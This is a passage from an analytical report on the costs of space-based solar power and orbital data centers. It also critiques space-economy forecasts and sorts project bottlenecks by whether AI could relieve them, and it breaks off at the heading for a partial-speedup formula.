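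The satellites had to be huge because a microwave beam spreads. The spot on the ground is roughly 2.44 · λ · d / D wide, where λ is the wavelength, d the distance and D the width of the transmitting antenna. With 12-centimetre waves and a one-kilometre antenna, the spot is almost 11 km across. Sending less power doesn't shrink the spot, so a small power station in that orbit would need as much land as a large one.

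The *2024 Survey of Space Based Solar Power*, published by Virtus Solis, a company developing its own system, gives the 1970s cost estimates as $102 billion for the first satellite and $11.2 billion for each one after it, in 1977 dollars. That averages $2,540 per kilowatt over sixty satellites, but the first would cost $20,400 per kilowatt. Each would weigh 34,000 to 51,000 tonnes, depending on the type of solar cell, which is at least 12 times the mass the world now launches in a year. The design was not meant to be the best possible, and a better one would deliver a gigawatt or less and need a smaller receiver, according to an article in *Space Solar Power Review* (1981).

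### Where the power goes

NASA studied orbital solar power again in the 1990s and in 2024. *Space-Based Solar Power* (Rodgers, Gertsen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of two designs that would each deliver 2 gigawatts from geostationary orbit starting in 2050. The first uses a swarm of mirrors to keep sunlight on its solar cells 99.7% of the year and weighs 5,900 tonnes. The second uses flat panels with solar cells on one side and microwave emitters on the other. It is simpler, but it generates power only 60% of the time and weighs 10,000 tonnes.

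The table follows the power through the mirror design.

| Step | Share kept | Megawatts left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the panels | | 15,689 |
| Solar cells | 35% | 5,491 |
| Voltage conversion in orbit | 90% | 4,942 |
| Electricity to microwaves | 70% | 3,459 |
| Transmitting antenna | 90% | 3,113 |
| Atmosphere | 98% | 3,051 |
| Share of the beam that hits the receiver | 95% | 2,899 |
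| Receiver | 78% | 2,261 |
| Conversion for the grid | 90% | 2,035 |

Solar farms on Earth also lose most of the sunlight in their cells, so it is fairer to compare the two starting from the electricity the cells generate. The satellite delivers 37% of that electricity to the grid. A panel in near-constant orbital sunlight generates three to five times as much electricity as the same panel at a good site on Earth. Beaming losses reduce that advantage to between 1.1 and 1.9 times, before accounting for launch costs.

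### Why free launch would not be enough

Rodgers and colleagues put the cost of electricity at 61 cents per kilowatt-hour for the mirror design and $1.59 for the flat panels. They compared these costs with 2 to 5 cents for low-carbon sources on Earth in 2050.

Launch accounts for 71% of the mirror design's cost. The study assumes $100 million per Starship flight, less a 15% bulk discount, or $850 per kilogram to low Earth orbit. Each loaded Starship needs 12 tanker flights to refuel it for the trip to geostationary orbit, so delivering 100 tonnes there takes 13 flights and costs $11,050 per kilogram. The hardware delivers 344 watts per kilogram and lasts ten years, so the formula gives 37 cents per kilowatt-hour for launch alone. The study's own figure works out to 43 cents, and NASA's 3% discount rate probably explains most of the difference.

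Even if launch were free, the remaining 29% of the cost would come to 18 cents, more than three times the cost of the most expensive alternative on Earth. The study also tested other changes, first one at a time and then several together.

| Change to the mirror design | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|
| None | 61 |
| Starship flight costs $50 million | 39 |
| Starship flight costs $10 million | 22 |
| Electric thrusters carry cargo up from low orbit | 23 |
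| Hardware lasts 15 years | 45 |
| First units of all space hardware cost 90% less | 46 |
| Solar cells are 50% efficient | 46 |
| Manufacturing costs fall faster with experience | 55 |
| $50 million flights, electric thrusters, 15-year life, 50% cells, cheaper robots for assembly and disposal, faster learning | 3–4 |

The baseline is pessimistic about propulsion, since satellite operators have used electric thrusters to reach geostationary orbit for over a decade, but correcting that alone still leaves the cost at 23 cents. With all the changes in the last row, launch adds less than a cent per kilowatt-hour, because the hardware needs no tankers, lasts longer and produces more power per kilogram.

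The threshold launch price changes just as much. With the baseline hardware, even free launch would not be enough. With the improved hardware at 4 cents, launch to low orbit could cost about $1,000 per kilogram before the total passed 5 cents, ignoring interest. If the competitor on Earth charges 3 cents, even free launch would again not be enough. Space Universities Network's *Space Based Solar Power* gives a ceiling of $200 per kilogram, but that is the price to geostationary orbit for hardware that delivers about 150 watts per kilogram, so it is not comparable to a Starship price to low orbit.

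### British and European estimates

Two studies from 2022 estimated a cost of 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a tenth of NASA's figure. Rodgers and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about future technology and supply chains.

One of those assumptions is how much power each kilogram delivers. *Feasibility of Small-Scale Space Based Solar Power Systems for Early Market Adoption* (Baxter, Ward and White, 2026) reports the designers' own figures without verifying them. Thales Alenia Space's design for the European Space Agency delivers 150 watts per kilogram, and the large design by the British company Space Solar delivers 670. At $1,000 per kilogram to the working orbit and 15 years of nearly constant output, launch would add 5.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to the cost of electricity from the first design and 1.1 cents to that from the second.

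Baxter and colleagues studied a much smaller system for the British government, following up a 2021 estimate of £62 per megawatt-hour (in 2024 pounds) for a 2-gigawatt satellite. The smaller system has four satellites, each just under 100 tonnes so that it fits on one Starship. They fly between 556 and 7,821 km up, low enough for a small antenna to produce a usable beam, and take turns supplying receivers in Scotland, Canada and Japan. Scotland would have power 95.7% of the time, but each satellite would deliver power only 54% of the time.

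pv magazine's *Space-based solar could be competitive by 2040, UK government finds* (2026) reports that electricity from space-based solar power would cost £335 to £595 per megawatt-hour in 2030 and £87 to £129 in 2040, when it could compete with nuclear and tidal power. The 2040 range is 12 to 18 US cents per kilowatt-hour, still well above NASA's figures for sources on Earth.

Launch adds about £213 to the cost of each megawatt-hour in 2030, at the study's price of £1,687 per kilogram to that orbit. By 2040 it adds about £57 in the more cautious case, if the surcharge for the higher orbit stays the same. Cheaper rockets account for the least of this fall. On its own, the lower launch price would cut launch's contribution by 30%, while the fall in investors' required return from 20% to 9.1% would cut it by 36% and more powerful satellites would cut it by 40%. Investors will accept 9.1% only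 once the technology is proven, so the 2040 figure depends on somebody paying for the expensive early systems.

### Orbital computing and the $250 threshold

Computing in orbit avoids the losses from beaming power to Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) finds that orbital solar power matches the cost of off-grid power on Earth at a launch cost of about $250 per kilogram, and is cheaper than every current source at about $50. It estimates today's launch cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, close to the per-kilogram price of a fully loaded Falcon Heavy.

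The $250 figure is easy to rework by hand. The calculation assumes a Starlink-type array in an orbit that follows the line between day and night, where the Sun shines 95% of the time. The cells lose 8% of their output each year, so the array has to start about 50% oversized to supply a steady kilowatt after five years. It weighs 17.56 kg and costs $1,198. On Earth, a steady kilowatt from solar panels with batteries and a gas turbine for backup costs $5,590. The threshold is:

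p* = ($5,590 − $1,198) / 17.56 kg = $250 per kilogram

But this charges the whole cost of the Earth equipment to five years of use, although solar panels and turbines last much longer. Forethought's comparison of complete data centers spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years. The last column below does the same and includes an 8% yearly return for investors.

| Power source on Earth | Array in orbit | Threshold, 5-year life on Earth | Threshold, 20-year life on Earth |
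|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, batteries and gas | Starlink type | $250 | $65 |
| Solar, batteries and gas | Hypothetical lightweight type | $570 | $190 |
| Solar and batteries only | Starlink type | $1,090 | $400 |
| Solar and batteries only | Hypothetical lightweight type | $2,320 | $890 |

The five-year column suits a company that wants power immediately and expects its site to be worth little afterwards, perhaps because a grid connection will arrive. For anyone else, $250 overstates the break-even launch cost, and $65 is a better estimate for hardware like Starlink's. The $50 threshold is more reliable because Forethought compares orbital power with the lifetime cost of each source on Earth. At that launch cost, its two arrays produce power for roughly $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour.

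### The cost of a whole data center

Power is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Forethought's full model covers a gigawatt of computing for five years and includes $25.6 billion of chips and other computing hardware in every case.

| Data center | Total (billions of dollars) | Without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, off-grid solar and batteries | 42.5 | 16.9 |
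| Earth, off-grid solar and gas | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, $250 per kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, $100 per kg, lighter hardware | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, $50 per kg, much lighter hardware | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Forethought concludes that orbit reaches parity at a launch cost of around $100 per kilogram. But the three orbital cases change the hardware as well as the launch cost, so they don't isolate the effect of cheaper launch. Forethought's radiator figures imply a mass of about 44,000 tonnes per gigawatt in the $250 case and 35,000 in the $100 case. Orbit would match the cheapest option on Earth at about $60 per kilogram with the heavier hardware and about $140 with the lighter hardware.

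Other cost estimates look more pessimistic than Forethought's but partly agree with it. Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* reports $75 per watt in orbit against $17 on the ground, before computing hardware, and attributes most of the gap to launch. Launching Forethought's 44,000 tonnes at today's $1,500 per kilogram would cost $66 per watt, which is close to Futurum's orbital figure. Thunder Said Energy's *Data centers in space* projects that orbital data centers will cost twice as much as those on Earth.

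SpaceX assumes far lighter hardware, at 100 kilowatts per tonne. A gigawatt would then need only 10,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of the mass in Forethought's heavier case, and launching it at $250 per kilogram would cost $2.5 billion instead of $11 billion. Nobody has flown such a satellite, but if SpaceX can build them, orbital computing could pay at a much higher launch cost than Forethought estimates.

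The assumed price of the satellites is another weak point. In the online discussion of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, one critic said that Forethought allows about $4 per watt for the satellite's frame, thrusters, steering, communications and assembly, which is about a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge today. Even doubling that allowance would add $4 billion and lower the $140 threshold to about $55.

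### Getting rid of heat

Satellites have no air around them to carry heat away, so they have to radiate it as infrared light. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a slightly warmer radiator can be noticeably smaller. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought calculates that thin carbon-fibre panels would shed about 175 watts per kilogram at 20°C, and that even lighter panels would shed about 360 at 40°C. By its estimate, cooling would then be only 2% to 5% of total cost. Engineers have tested suitable materials on the ground, but nobody has flown such radiators at this scale.

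A reader found two errors in the calculation. It understated how much infrared radiation the panels absorb from Earth, and it counted Earth's warmth on only one side of the panel. Correcting both lowers the heat the panels shed at 20°C from 633 to 522 watts per square metre. Forethought's author accepted the first correction and estimated that the two together would add about 1% to total cost. The same reader argued that cooling on Earth costs about $0.7 billion per gigawatt, not the $2.5–3 billion in the model, and doubted that orbit would be cheaper. The reader agreed, however, that cooling doesn't invalidate the case for orbit.

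Failing to improve on the Space Station's radiators would matter more. Forethought puts the penalty at over $8 billion per gigawatt if launch costs $250 per kilogram. But at the Station's 13 watts per kilogram, the radiators alone would weigh 77,000 tonnes and cost $19 billion to launch, so the penalty looks at least twice as large. BCG's *Space-based data centers cost outlook* ranks cooling and in-orbit maintenance as the main bottlenecks, ahead of launch. There is little flight evidence so far. Starcloud, a start-up, launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025, but the satellite reportedly got too hot to run the chip around the clock.

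### Chips that nobody can replace

Technicians can replace a failed chip in a data center on Earth but not in orbit, where the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience with a cluster of 16,384 chips, so 62% (0.91⁵) still work after five years. It therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware except the chips, which it excludes because operators on Earth also have to buy replacements.

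The 38% figure is a compromise between 25% and 60%. On average, about 80% of the chips are working over the five years, so 25% more hardware would deliver the same total computing as if none had failed. An operator who needed full capacity on the last day would have to launch 60% more at the start.

Nobody knows the hardware's failure rate in orbit. Launch shakes the hardware and radiation wears it down, but orbit has no dust or humidity. If the rate were 18% a year, the cost in the $100 case would rise from $35.0 billion to about $36.7 billion, which would eliminate its advantage over solar and gas on Earth.

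Critics also object to the satellites' fixed five-year life. An owner on Earth can keep old chips running while they are still useful, sell them, or replace them early and keep the building, whereas an orbital operator has to bring the whole satellite down. One of these critics suggested a permanent station that keeps its radiators and panels while robots change the chips. That would spread the launch cost over decades, but it needs repair craft that don't exist yet.

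### Google's Suncatcher design

Networking limits what orbital computers can do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, at around 10 terabits per second per link, while today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly the satellites very close together, because a receiver collects much more light at short range. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, at an altitude of 650 km, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. Their simulations suggest that the satellites could hold formation with little fuel. The team also sent 800 gigabits per second each way through open air in a laboratory bench test.

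They also tested one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam. A shielded chip in this orbit would absorb about 750 rad of radiation in five years. The memory began to show faults at 2,000 rad, and the chip had no permanent failure at up to 15,000. Radiation would also cause undetected errors in about one in three million answers. That rate is probably acceptable for inference (running a finished model to answer queries), but the effect on training is unknown. The test was too short to show how a chip would hold up after running hot for five years.

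Inference suits orbit better than training does because each query is independent. A reader of Forethought's report worried that each satellite would be in a user's view for only a few minutes. The author replied that other satellites could relay the query and the answer, as they do for satellite internet, which would add about 0.2 seconds of delay in a bad case. Bain's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid* also expects inference to come first.

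Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram is lenient because it compares the cost of launch alone with the entire power bill on Earth, leaving no money for the satellite. A Starlink satellite weighs 575 kg, generates an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years, so launching it at $200 per kilogram costs about $810 per kilowatt per year. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 for the same power. The Starlink figure also excludes the mass of AI chip racks. At Forethought's 44 kg per kilowatt, the launch would cost $1,760 per kilowatt per year. The Google team says this is not a full economic analysis and leaves repair, cooling and fast links to the ground for later work.

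### SpaceX's million satellites

In early 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, to let it operate up to a million data-center satellites. It hopes to deploy the first as early as 2028. If each lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would require launching 200,000 a year, about 65 times as many as SpaceX launched in 2025. Like the request for 456 Starship flights, the million-satellite figure is better read as an upper limit than as a plan. Starcloud has since applied for 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600.

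SpaceX warns in its prospectus that its estimates of market size and growth rest partly on management's assumptions and may prove inaccurate. The sources it lists for market data include a paper on orbital data centers by Starcloud's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in the paper's conclusions.

Crowding is a risk for every operator. Forethought says a million satellites would be roughly 50 times today's total, with many of them in an orbital region that already has a lot of debris. Starlink has had no confirmed failure from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years. This suggests that the risk to each satellite is low at today's density, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk with 50 times as many satellites. Thunder Said Energy considers debris the most likely thing to stop orbital data centers, because their solar arrays are so large.

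SpaceX would launch its own computing satellites at cost, as it does with Starlink, while its rivals would pay full price. Forethought estimates that a Starship launch would cost $93 per kilogram if each stage flew ten times and $51 if each flew 25 times. At a 75% profit margin, customers would pay $372 per kilogram for a launch that cost SpaceX $93. Orbital computing could therefore become profitable for SpaceX years before it did for Google or Starcloud.

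### How soon

Forethought expects that, without transformative AI, orbital data centers will provide no meaningful share of computing before 2030. It thinks they could credibly make up much or even most of new computing capacity during the 2030s. In its fast scenario, Starship flies more than 10,000 times in 2028, and as much as 100 gigawatts of data centers is in orbit by the end of 2030. In its slow scenario, Starship flies 1,095 times in 2031 and carries about 4 gigawatts to orbit, while builders on Earth may add 100 gigawatts by 2030.

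Starship has not yet reflown an upper stage, so even the slow scenario looks early. If flights grew as fast as SpaceX's tonnage did from 2019 to 2025, they would reach 1,095 a year in about 2037. If they grew as fast as American aircraft production did in the Second World War, they would reach that rate in 2033. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter gave less than a 5% chance of either $100 per kilogram or daily Starship flights by 2032. That seems too low, since the early to mid-2030s are a reasonable central guess for daily flights, but it is closer to these growth projections than the fast scenario.

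Putting most new capacity in orbit in the 2030s would therefore require either much faster growth in launches or hardware as light as SpaceX promises. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, the same 1,095 flights would carry 16 gigawatts instead of 4.

Transformative AI might speed up the move to orbit, but Forethought notes that it might also delay it if companies in a hurry first burn more oil and gas on Earth. AI could help orbital computing even before launch gets cheaper, by designing lighter satellites and chips that fail less often. Halving the mass per kilowatt doubles the launch cost per kilogram that a project can afford, provided the lighter hardware costs no more to build.

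## Reading forecasts of the size of the space economy

Most forecasters quote one dollar figure for the whole "space economy", such as $1.1 trillion in 2040 or $1.8 trillion in 2035. Few work out the costs of individual space businesses, as the estimates for orbital power and computing do. Most of the money in the totals is spent on Earth, so a forecaster has to break them down before using them to predict what people will build in space.

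### What the totals include

Space Foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at $686 billion, up 12% on the year before.

| Part of the total, 2025 | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation and timing services | 280 | 41% |
| Ground stations and equipment, including navigation receivers | 140 | 20% |
| Satellite television and radio | 73 | 11% |
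| Satellite communications, including broadband | 28 | 4% |
| Earth observation | 4 | 1% |
| All other commercial activity, including satellite manufacturing and launch | about 19 | 3% |
| Government budgets | 141 | 21% |

The largest item covers map apps, fleet tracking, location-based advertising and similar services, nearly all of which use free signals from government satellites. Revenue from these services rose by $43 billion in 2025, about 60% of the growth in the whole space economy. This increase required hardly any new hardware in orbit, because the same 32 GPS satellites can serve any number of users.

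The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, publishes another count. Satellite Markets' *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026) puts the association's 2025 total at $429 billion, up only 3%. The commercial satellite industry makes up $303 billion of that, according to Ex Terra's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026). The $429 billion total differs from the other count by $257 billion, and different treatment of navigation services probably explains most of the gap.

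### Narrower counts

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, tried to count only what people pay for services from space, for activity in space, and for the equipment to receive its signals. Crane, Linck and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Space Economy*, arrived at $167 billion for 2016, about half of the Satellite Industry Association's $339 billion. They made three main corrections:

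- **Double counting, about $20 billion.** If customers pay a satellite operator $100 million and it spends $30 million of that on a launch, adding up both companies' revenue gives $130 million. The customers paid only $100 million.
- **Services produced on Earth, about $80 billion.** The satellite broadcaster DISH spent about 60% of its revenue on programming and other subscriber costs, and only about 5% on its satellites and transmissions.
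- **Devices with other uses, about $70 billion.** For a phone that receives navigation signals, Crane and colleagues counted the chip and not the phone.

Government budgets made up almost half of what remained.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis avoids double counting by measuring value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. According to slides published by FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods, the bureau identifies space-related goods and services in its national accounts, separates out the space part of each, and works out which industries produce it. On this measure, *New and Revised Statistics for the U.S. Space Economy, 2017–2022* (Highfill, Georgi and Surfield, 2024) puts the US space economy at $131.8 billion in 2022, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Industry-level Detail Provides New Insights on the Growing Space Economy* (2026) puts it at $142.5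 billion in 2023. Both figures are about 0.5% of GDP. Space manufacturing contributes only about 0.1% of GDP, according to the OECD's *United States*.

A broad enough definition of the space economy gives it a far larger share of GDP. OECD's *Governments remain central to fostering competitiveness and innovation in the space economy* (2026) reports that satellites support close to a fifth of GDP in some member countries. That figure is useful for judging how much damage a satellite failure could do, but it doesn't measure industry in space.

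Estimates of the space economy's size can agree by accident. In *Rational Exuberance*, Jones and Weeden (2024) divided an official US figure of $131 billion by America's estimated 37% share of the industry to get a world total of $354 billion, which was fairly close to several other estimates. But the US figure measures value added, which excludes purchases from other firms, while most of the other estimates add up revenue. Gross output includes those purchases, so it is closer to revenue. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Exploring the 2023 Space Economy* puts US gross output from space at $240.9 billion, and dividing that by 37% gives a world total of about $650 billion.

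These accounts also track activity in orbit only weakly. Gross output rose 11% between 2019 and 2023, before adjusting for inflation, while the tonnage SpaceX launched rose tenfold.

### How forecasters apply a growth rate

Once they have a starting total, forecasters usually assume steady growth:

S = S₀ · (1 + g)ⁿ

A constant-growth forecast is S₀(1 + g)ⁿ, where S₀ is the total today, g is the yearly growth rate and n is the number of years. The US Chamber of Commerce used only this calculation in 2018. As Crane and colleagues report, it took $383.5 billion for 2017, applied the previous decade's growth rate of 6%, and got about $1.5 trillion for 2040. A rate of 5% would have given $1.2 trillion, and 7% would have given $1.8 trillion.

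Bank of America's forecast of $2.7 trillion for 2045 involves the most activity in space, including 1,000 people living off Earth, a lunar habitat, orbital solar power and asteroid mining. The bank took the figure from the rocket company United Launch Alliance, which had produced it in a brainstorming session.

### Morgan Stanley's $1.1 trillion

Morgan Stanley's *Space* (2018) projects that the space economy will grow from $350 billion to $1.1 trillion by 2040, with satellite broadband supplying half of the increase. Most of broadband's contribution would come from what the bank calls second-order effects, the extra revenue that social media, advertising and online shopping companies would earn from new internet users. The breakdown in Crane and colleagues puts these effects at $412 billion, or 54% of the increase. Satellite internet itself would grow from $2 billion to $85 billion, which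 is 11% of the increase.

Without second-order effects, Morgan Stanley's forecast is about $690 billion, and growth falls from 4.9% a year to 3.0%. The Swiss bank UBS estimated second-order effects of $720 billion but left them out of its $926 billion total. Morgan Stanley's total is therefore larger, although UBS expected far more revenue from the satellites themselves.

### The World Economic Forum's $1.8 trillion

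The World Economic Forum's *Space* (2024), written with the consultancy McKinsey, projects that the space economy will grow from $630 billion in 2023 to $1.79 trillion in 2035. It divides the total into "backbone", which is government spending plus the revenue of companies that provide space hardware and services, and "reach", which is the revenue that space technology helps other companies earn. The backbone would grow 7% a year to $755 billion, and the reach 11% a year to $1,035 billion.

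Three kinds of app supply much of the growth:

| Revenue counted as reach | 2023 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | $61 billion | $300 billion |
| Vehicle sharing | $11 billion | $64 billion |
| Food and grocery delivery | $100 billion | $334 billion |

Together they add $526 billion, or 45% of the forecast increase. The Forum leaves out the price of the meal but counts all of the delivery platform's revenue, reasoning that the service could not have reached its present scale without satellite navigation. One space business expert told Jones and Weeden that the total could use a "haircut" of perhaps 25%.

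Some of the forecast growth is probably inflation. The Forum describes its figures as constant dollars, but it compares them with nominal GDP growth and expects inflation to offset a decline in satellite television revenue. McKinsey's *Space* describes the $1.8 trillion as "accounting for inflation", which could mean that inflation is included or that it has been removed. If the figures include the assumed inflation of 3% a year, the 2035 total is worth about $1.26 trillion in 2023 dollars and real growth is 5.9% a year.

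The Forum's scenarios show that the total depends little on rockets. If access to space stalls, with launch costs staying high and private investment dwindling, the Forum still expects $1.5 trillion in 2035, only 16% below its main forecast.

### How the forecasts have done so far

The table gives the growth rate that each forecast implies.

| Forecast | Starting total | Forecast total | Growth a year |
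|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | $340 billion (2016) | $926 billion (2040) | 4.3% |
| Morgan Stanley | $350 billion (2016) | $1.1 trillion (2040) | 4.9% |
| US Chamber of Commerce | $383.5 billion (2017) | $1.5 trillion (2040) | 6.1% |
| Bank of America | $339 billion (2016) | $2.7 trillion (2045) | 7.4% |
| Space Foundation, made in 2024 | $570 billion (2023) | $772 billion (2027) | 7.9% |
| World Economic Forum | $630 billion (2023) | $1.79 trillion (2035) | 9.1% |

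Crane and colleagues give 9% for Bank of America, but that rate would reach $2.7 trillion in 2040, not 2045.

The Satellite Industry Association's figures are the fairest test of Morgan Stanley's forecast, which started from them. By those figures, the industry grew 2.6% a year from 2016 to 2025. US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the industry shrank slightly after inflation. Steady growth towards $1.1 trillion would have reached about $540 billion by 2025, but the actual total was $429 billion. Reaching $1.1 trillion now requires growth of 6.5% a year. Morgan Stanley's *Space* (2020) repeated the forecast as "more than $1 trillion" and still gave $350 billion as the current size.

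The trade group doesn't count second-order effects, however. Without them, the same method gives about $445 billion for 2025, close to the actual figure. But the errors in the parts partly cancel out. The bank expected satellite television to hold steady at around $100 billion, but it had fallen to $66 billion by 2025. Satellite internet did better than expected. Steady growth from $2 billion to $85 billion would have brought revenue to about $8 billion by 2025, but SpaceX's connectivity business alone took in $11.4 billion. The part of the forecast that depended most on launching satellites was too low, even though the total was too high.

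Morgan Stanley's forecast looks much better against Space Foundation's total of $686 billion, which is well above the $540 billion path. But Space Foundation's published totals rise 16% from 2016 to 2017, from $329 billion to $383.5 billion, and it now says that only 2021 and 2025 had double-digit growth in the past decade. It must have revised its figures or changed what it counts. Space Foundation's *Global Space Economy Grows in 2019 to $423.8 Billion* (2020) provides a later starting point. Using it avoids the 2017 jump, though perhaps not later revisions, and gives growth of 8.3% a year to 2025.

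The Space Foundation's own forecast for 2027 is on track. Satellite Markets' *The Space Report 2025 Q2 Highlights Record US$ 613 Bil* (2025) reports growth of 7.8% for 2024, almost exactly the forecast rate, and growth in 2025 exceeded that rate. But navigation services supplied most of the latest growth, so the forecast's accuracy so far is poor evidence about expansion in space.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

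In its prospectus, SpaceX estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion. An addressable market is the revenue a company could earn if it won every customer it might conceivably serve. Unlike a forecast, it requires no date or estimate of how many customers will buy. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the breakdown, and the last column of the table adds SpaceX's actual revenue.

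| Market | Addressable (billions of dollars) | Share | SpaceX's revenue in 2025 (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 370 | 1.3% | 4.1 |
| Connectivity | 1,600 | 5.6% | 11.4 |
| AI | 26,500 | 93% | 3.2 |

Enterprise AI applications account for $22.7 trillion, or 80% of the total. A company that sells AI software to businesses can earn the same revenue whether it runs the software on Earth or in orbit.

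The $2.4 trillion estimate for AI infrastructure is more closely tied to hardware. If that is yearly spending, it would pay for about 330 gigawatts of computing at the cost Forethought gives for a data center on Earth. Putting all of it in orbit would take 3.3 million tonnes of satellites at the 100 kilowatts per tonne that SpaceX assumes, but the market estimate would be the same if all of it were on the ground.

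Investment banks now mix AI and space in their forecasts. According to Rallies' *Morgan Stanley Predicts SpaceX Revenue Reaching $3.4 Trillion by 2040*, Morgan Stanley expects AI to drive SpaceX's revenue up by 41% a year. SpaceX's revenue in 2040 would be three times what the bank once forecast for the whole space economy that year. Morgan Stanley was one of the lead banks selling SpaceX's shares, and Jones and Weeden warn that such conflicts of interest can bias forecasts.

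### Which parts bear on expansion off Earth

Only a small part of the space economy in these forecasts bears on space expansion. The World Economic Forum forecasts a total of $1.79 trillion for 2035. Commercial satellites, rockets, ground operations and support services make up $79 billion of that, and tourism, mining and manufacturing in space make up another $9 billion, which together is about 5%. Government spending on exploration and launch is also relevant, but much of the rest of government spending goes to intelligence, research and Earth observation.

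A forecast's physical assumptions are easier to check than its revenue figures. The Forum expects launch prices per kilogram to fall 40% by 2035. It also expects an average of 210 launches a year until 2030, then 160 a year as rockets get bigger. There were 325 launches worldwide in 2025, although the Forum's figure may exclude some government launches. It expects in-orbit manufacturing to earn only $1–2 billion a year by 2035, and orbital solar power to come after 2035.

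Even launch revenue is an unreliable guide to the tonnage launched. Launching 2,800 tonnes at $2,700 per kilogram brings in $7.6 billion, and so does launching 50,000 tonnes at about $150 per kilogram. A company that launches its own satellites may also record no launch sale, as is the case for most of the tonnage SpaceX launches today.

None of these forecasts models an economy transformed by AI. Morgan Stanley's 2018 forecast mentions AI as another source of demand for data, and the Forum mentions it mainly as a tool for analysing satellite data and planning deliveries. Neither covers what would happen if AI and robots could design and build the rockets, satellites and factories. SpaceX's estimate does assume enormous AI spending, since $22.7 trillion is around a fifth of world GDP, but it doesn't cover how such AI would change the cost or speed of building in space.

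Under some counting rules, the measured space economy could shrink even while robots were building far more hardware in orbit. The World Economic Forum counts all of a ride-hailing company's revenue as part of the space economy, but only 1–2% of a robotaxi company's, because robotaxis also rely on many other sensors. If AI replaced every human driver on these platforms, the $300 billion forecast for ride-hailing would shrink to $3–6 billion.

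## Separating the work AI can do from physical limits

Anyone adding AI to a forecast of the space industry has to work out which costs and delays it could reduce. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares adding intelligence when something else is the limit to hiring more pilots for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

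For a space project it is more practical to sort delays by what would remove them. This also gives five groups: cognitive work (design, analysis, software, planning and paperwork), skilled manual work, capital and construction time, permissions, and physical law. A forecaster can sort a bottleneck like this:

1. Split it into steps and note how long each one takes.
2. If a step would take just as long with unlimited money, workers and legal freedom, put it under physical law.
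3. If it would end as soon as an official agreed, put it under permissions.
4. If it has to wait for a building, machine or vehicle that doesn't exist yet, put it under capital and construction time.
5. Of the remaining work, whatever needs hands on site is skilled manual work, and whatever a person could do from a desk is cognitive work.

| Bottleneck | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a test flight failed | Cognitive work | The data exist, and someone has to interpret them |
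| Writing an environmental review | Cognitive work | Most of it is modelling and drafting |
| Inspecting and repairing a landed booster | Skilled manual work | Crews have to reach and handle the parts |
| Welding and tiling new upper stages | Skilled manual work | More trained workers raise output until the factory is full |
| Launch pads and propellant plants | Capital and construction time | A finished design is no use until the pad exists |
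| Water for launches | Capital and construction time | More pipes and tanks would solve it |
| Proving that refuelling in orbit works | Capital and construction time | SpaceX has to build and fly two ships to find out |
| Public comment periods | Permissions | The government sets their length |
| Airspace and beach closures | Permissions | Officials decide how much risk and disruption to accept |
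| The gap between departures to Mars | Physical law | It follows from the two planets' orbits |
| Signal delay to Mars | Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light |
| Propellant needed per tonne of cargo | Physical law | It follows from the rocket equation |

Several of these limits already affect Starship. *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026) quotes the satellite analyst Tim Farrar, who expects that until SpaceX can reuse upper stages, the launch rate will depend on how fast it can build them. Each launch uses about a million gallons of water to dampen the noise, and an analyst quoted in The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops $15 billion in rush for airline-like rocketry* says the water system can't supply launches on the scale SpaceX wants.

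Some delays belong to more than one group. The FAA's *Starship-Super Heavy LC-39A Final EIS Executive Summary* (2026) covers a Starship pad in Florida. The agency announced the review in May 2024 and finished it in January 2026, about 20 months later. The public had 45 days to comment on the review's scope and 52 days to comment on the draft, together about 16% of that time. Much of the rest was analysis and drafting, which AI could speed up, though the FAA also had to consult other agencies. At a neighbouring site, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Starship Super Heavy Launch*, SpaceX is already allowed to build, but permission to launch is waiting on cognitive work, the FAA's analysis of the effect on air traffic.

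AI without robots would mostly speed up cognitive work, but it could also help people do manual work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. The estimate assumes that workers become twice as productive, better organisation triples output, and former office workers double the manual workforce. The gain for SpaceX would probably be smaller, because the estimate relies on ordinary firms catching up with the best ones, and SpaceX is already far ahead of other launch companies.

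### The partial-speedup formula

If AI speeds up only part of a project, the whole project speeds up by:

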